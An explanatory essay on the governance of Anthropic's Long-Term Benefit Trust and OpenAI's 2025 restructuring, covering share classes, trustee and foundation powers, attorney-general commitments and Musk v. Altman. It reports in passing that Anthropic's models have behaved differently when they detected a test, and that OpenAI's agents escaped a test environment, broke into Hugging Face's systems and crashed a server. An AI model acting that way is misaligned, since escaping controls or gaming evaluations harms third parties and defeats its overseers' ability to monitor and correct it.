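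Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, make the fullest case for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They argue that the founders needed a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit, because the founders believed a lab could not lead on safety without also succeeding commercially. The company makes that commitment by giving the trust the right to elect directors. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions and can request information and resources from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic expected the trustees to ensure that managers had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

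The lawyers were equally concerned that the trustees might go wrong. Annual terms make the trustees re-evaluate one another, and they must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. The trustees and the stockholders can agree to change the arrangement, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time. Morley and colleagues call this override a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, and describe the whole trust as a modest experiment.

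### The objections

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose is to make Anthropic balance profit against its mission and the interests of the people the company affects, but those people have no right to enforce the trust. Delaware lets a purpose trust name its enforcers, and Anthropic's named the company and large, long-standing stockholders. If the trustees became too deferential to the company, the company would have little reason to sue them.

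In 2024, Stein-Perlman criticized the supermajority provision more sharply in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could assess the failsafe without knowing the percentages, which the company had not published. Amazon and Google might together hold enough shares to make a supermajority easy to reach. Stockholders might never need to use the power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them. He wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and suspected that it had not done so because the details would look bad. He did not argue that the trust should be free of any check.

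One reader replied that "powerless" was a huge overstatement, since a power with legal and political limits is still a power. He would use the word only if a simple majority of stockholders could override the trust. Another asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The first reader thought it had not, because the firing might have held under slightly different facts, and prediction markets had at times put the chance of Altman's quick return well below half. A third objected that the odds reflected only traders' uncertainty about how strong each side was. They disagreed about informal power, which a trust agreement cannot settle.

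### What the listing disclosed

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its filing for the listing on 26 October 2026, which resolved the complaint about secrecy. The company now has five classes of common stock, described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and in its amended filing of 17 November.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
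|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Class T directors | No |

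The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders can choose all three directors if they agree among themselves. The trust has had the right to elect the other four since February 2026. But according to Ortutay, it nominates one of those four and cannot appoint or remove her without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The trust can therefore choose and dismiss only three of the seven directors on its own.

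Even the seats it controls have not always been full. In early October, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted three directors in the trust's four seats:

- Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, whom loops placed there by process of elimination
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whose appointment by the trust Anthropic announced

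The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

The new structure largely resolves Stein-Perlman's worry about Amazon and Google. Zinner puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Stockholders also cannot override the trust through the company's charter, at least in the version that loops examined. That version required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one.

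The override still exists, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, investors have lost most of their power over the trustees, and the staff have gained some. At OpenAI, almost the entire staff sided with a founder against the board. The same alliance at Anthropic would have a legal procedure for overruling the trust, as well as the threat to leave.

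The founders lose their power when their Class F share lapses, which happens after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share has lapsed.

The filing shows that outsiders would still struggle to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, outside stockholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before they sue, and keep it until the case ends. The founders' Class F share is excluded from that calculation. If Class N shares are excluded too, Amazon and Google cannot use their large holdings to qualify, and a group of Class A holders would need stock worth about $100 billion. Someone with $2 million of stock can sue Anthropic's directors for failing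 to balance interests as the law requires, but almost nobody outside the company can sue the trustees for failing to oversee those directors. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can each enforce the agreement, but all of them are insiders in some way.

### Replaying November 2023

If Anthropic's outside directors came to distrust their chief executive, as OpenAI's did, the trust could not dismiss him itself. If the three directors elected by the general vote supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him, including the one who needed a founder-controlled committee's approval. This is only somewhat harder than what OpenAI's directors faced, since they also needed four votes and got the last one from a founder.

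The trust would help more after the vote. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so once they gave in to staff and investors, no other body could resist. If Anthropic's directors resigned under the same pressure, the trustees would choose the replacements for at least three seats. The trustees own no shares and do not work alongside the staff. A revolt would have to overcome them too, or go through the override. This improves on OpenAI's design, although the trustees would face the same informal pressure from employees, and from Amazon and Google as investors, that OpenAI's board faced from its staff and Microsoft.

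The trust is poorly suited to smaller disagreements. Gadinis told Ortutay that it cannot decide everyday matters, and that trustees who disagree with management must remove directors and may not be able to remove a majority. Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees one power that is more direct. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems make the danger unavoidable, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment, as Sharma explains. A company in a race would find this argument the most tempting, so the veto is well placed, but it depends on management recognising that its case relies on the argument.

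The trustees also have to be able to judge such a report. The original five included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. The others by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Weiss's doubt about relying on outsiders to assess technical danger applies to these trustees, though they may be well suited to noticing when a chief executive is misleading them.

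No open conflict like OpenAI's has tested the trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, compared Anthropic with OpenAI on the day of the listing and found it unclear whether their safety commitments and committees work. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told him that the trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve on it, and that he had seen no explicit rule leaving the decision to release a dangerous model to the board. Trustees might avoid conflict by quietly choosing good directors or by never objecting to anything, and outsiders would have difficulty telling which had happened.

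### A required committee, and how the companies behave

In their 2025 article, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI companies to have a safety committee on their boards, which would leave less to each company's discretion. The requirement would at least make particular directors responsible for safety, and a chief executive could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient.

Anthropic already has a board committee on safety and risk, which helps oversee the security of its models. The value of a compulsory version would depend on its powers, such as whether it could stop a release or only receive reports. Either kind of committee would need accurate information, and Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements. The company warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it does not monitor every deployment. A safety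 committee of OpenAI's outside directors would have depended on management for information, just as the board did.

Lévesque's November 2026 comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is more pessimistic about structure in general, finding that all three companies resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. Google is an ordinary corporation with neither a controlling charity nor a trust, so if the other two behave the same way, their legal forms have made less difference than their founders hoped.

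Some evidence counts against a strong reading of Lévesque's finding. In a letter that opens the prospectus, Anthropic's founders write that they held back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis also points to Anthropic's clash with the US government over a policy against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These choices probably cost the company money. But the founders were telling the story to investors, as evidence that customers could trust the company, and restraint that builds trust may earn the money back later. Management also wanted to hold the model back, whereas the trust was built for cases in which the founders want to release a model and the trustees think they should not.

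## Did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring keep the charity in control, and who can enforce it?

OpenAI's charity still appoints the whole board of the business and can stop the release of a model. In 2025 it gave up direct management of the business, along with its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if the charity neglects the powers it kept. Members of the public generally cannot, and Elon Musk, a founding donor, sued and lost.

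### From separation to recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review on 9 October in response to earlier news of the idea. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

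Opponents of the restructuring wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In the open letter Not For Private Gain, lawyers, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring.

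On 5 May, OpenAI dropped its December plan to end nonprofit control. It credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, while the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. No court ruled on whether the plan was lawful.

The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the plan and with the earlier structure.

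| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The charity | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | Never by requirement | On safety and security |
| The charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | About 26%, plus a warrant |
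| The charity's rights over AGI | It would govern AGI | None mentioned | None beyond its other powers |

### What the Foundation and Microsoft received

Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) puts the whole business at $500 billion and the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. OpenAI has since sold more shares, diluting the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages, but the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

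The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares that would be.

Whether this was a good bargain for the charity depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If the business paid out $800 billion, the charity would have received about $16 billion under the old terms and would receive $208 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and would now receive $2.6 trillion, not counting the warrant. In this example, the new terms are better for the charity up to a payout of about $1.35 trillion. The charity gave up the most in the extreme case for which the founders had designed the caps, where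 AGI produces more wealth than any company ever has.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, since the warrant pays nothing unless OpenAI grows enormously. The safety committee that can delay a model is part of the same Foundation.

Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity. In October 2025 the two companies extended the licence to 2032 and included AGI in it. They also agreed that an independent expert panel must confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, which the nonprofit's board could previously decide alone. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, although OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft therefore has less power to cut off OpenAI's computing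 than in 2023, but stronger rights to the technology OpenAI develops.

### Can money replace control?

When a nonprofit hospital or health insurer becomes a for-profit company, the law generally requires its assets to stay in charitable use. Regulators usually make sure the charity receives fair value for what it gives up and can spend the money on similar work. The petitioners compared OpenAI to the health organisations that converted in the 1990s.

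Not For Private Gain argued that fair value would not be enough, because OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity and no sum of money would serve that purpose better than control of a leading AI company. A charity that sells a hospital can pay for patients' care elsewhere, but OpenAI's nonprofit could not easily buy the same influence over another AI laboratory. The letter relied on Delaware case law under which an act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is beyond the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approve it. The signatories also noted that Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that nonprofit control and the profit caps kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

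OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition on 15 May with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which makes two main arguments. First, it argues that the mission needs more capital than donors or capped investors would supply. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Second, OpenAI denied that it was converting a charity. The charity would exchange its main assets, which were its interests in the business, for shares in the PBC, and it would remain in control. On this view, nobody needed to value that control, because the charity was not selling it.

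The first argument is a good reason to remove the caps and issue ordinary shares, but a weaker reason for the December plan, because a company can sell ordinary shares while a charity appoints its board, as OpenAI has done since. The second argument depends on what counts as control. The charity kept the power to choose the directors but gave up much of its earlier power to run the business for the mission. Nobody has shown how the 26% stake accounts for that loss.

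The endowment also serves the mission only when the Foundation spends it. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that in March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of its stake. The law would require a private foundation to spend around 5%.

### What the attorneys general required

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for commitments that are nearly the same in both states. The fullest public text of these commitments is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October.

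The Foundation controls the business through Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. This stock is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in their commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that vote for directors. That should protect the Foundation's position if OpenAI goes public, because new shareholders could not get a vote on appointments unless the Foundation agreed.

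Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote, then at the October 2025 stakes the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined votes, including Microsoft's, to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. The Foundation would still have chosen the replacement.

The Foundation's board can give up the Foundation's Class N rights. The Foundation must tell California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a material cut in those rights. The agreement does not give Bonta a veto, so he would probably have to ask a court to stop the change.

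On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. On everything else, they balance the mission against shareholders' returns, as directors of any PBC do. For example, they may not consider lost sales when deciding whether to delay a model that could help criminals break into computers, though they probably may when deciding whether to lobby against an AI law. A Pentagon contract is harder to classify, and OpenAI has not published its definition of safety and security.

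The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and receives its safety information. A non-public contract between the Foundation and the PBC also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions.

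Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to sit only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their different duties. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all language about safety from its mission statement when it restructured. The removal probably matters less in law than it appears to, because the agreement ties both organisations to the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation. Ten months later Not For Private Gain, which opposes much of the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on this point.

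### The first year

By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had judged OpenAI compliant with five of 20 commitments and presumably compliant with eight more, for which there was little public evidence either way. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, including the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues.

Its main evidence on safety was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests.

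This is good evidence that OpenAI handled the tests badly, but weaker evidence that directors broke the rule, since nobody outside the company knows whether the decisions reached them or whether they weighed money against safety. The safety committee may have failed to act on warnings, or it may never have received any. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

The committee has used its powers at least sometimes. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had held up others by requesting more data, and that nobody had pushed back. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Although the Foundation can halt the PBC's models, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that it is a "grantmaking organization"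 and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The overlap between the boards is a more basic weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation considered dismissing the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the people voting would be judging themselves. They would also have to set aside the duty to shareholders that they have as PBC directors. According to Route Fifty, OpenAI did not respond in 2025 when the news organisation CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

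The second director to serve only the Foundation is Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also sits on the safety committee and observes the PBC's board without a vote. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is well qualified to judge the technical risks, so his appointment partly answers the objection that outside directors cannot.

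*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that marked the agreement's first anniversary, says OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests OpenAI made it for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. It also lists business dealings that could compromise directors, such as a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares.

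The Foundation had already explained the appointment differently, saying that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment met the condition, because the attorneys general asked for only two separate directors. The critics' complaint about the overlap is therefore as much about the agreement as about OpenAI's conduct under it. The complaint about Cerebras is more directly about conduct, and whether those directors handled their conflicts properly depends on what they disclosed and who approved the deal.

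### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

OpenAI's charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are all of humanity, too many people for the courts to handle if each had standing. The law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. In Delaware, Attorney General Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. California law gives Attorney General Bonta primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets in his state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

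A donor usually cannot sue a charity for misusing a gift, because the money no longer belongs to the donor and the loss falls on the public. Donors with continuing rights could also use lawsuits to run a charity from outside or to hurt a competitor. Some donors can sue, for instance if they reserved a right to enforce the terms or gave the money on trust for a specific purpose. California can also let a private person sue on the attorney general's behalf, as a "relator". Musk applied for this status, and California refused it in April 2025.

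The agreement with California applies only to OpenAI and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and sends their disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A member of the public who thinks the safety committee is not doing its job can complain to Bonta, but has no evident right to enforce the agreement.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk relied on the exception for gifts on trust, arguing that the $38 million he gave in OpenAI's first years had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business. OpenAI disputed that his gifts, some of them indirect, had created any enforceable trust. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, because Musk had not shown he was likely to win. But she offered him an early trial on the central claim.

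Musk's claims against OpenAI and its leaders for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment reached a jury in the spring of 2026. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

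The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit business in 2019, and Musk brought this case in 2024. The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had held Musk's gifts on trust or whether anyone had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

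Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, though the judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult. A week after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. To get a ruling on the charitable trust, Musk would first have to overturn the finding on timing.

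### The attorneys general return

Both attorneys general are investigating OpenAI again. Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that Bonta's office had begun an investigation in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and had then subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the security of its models. A month later, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena. The subpoenas compel OpenAI to hand over information, but they do not mean that either office has found a breach.

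If they find one, Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the agreement, and either office could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties to the charity. Both offices have reason to hesitate, because they negotiated the terms themselves and elected officials also care about local jobs. California's agreement opens with several paragraphs on OpenAI's contributions to the state's economy, and OpenAI's first commitment in it is to keep its headquarters in the state.

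The two attorneys general do have much better information than OpenAI's other critics. OpenAI had to give Bonta the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right, and senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter. Both offices can also use the subpoenas to ask what the committee knew about the escaped agents in June and early July, and whether it had the power to stop the tests.
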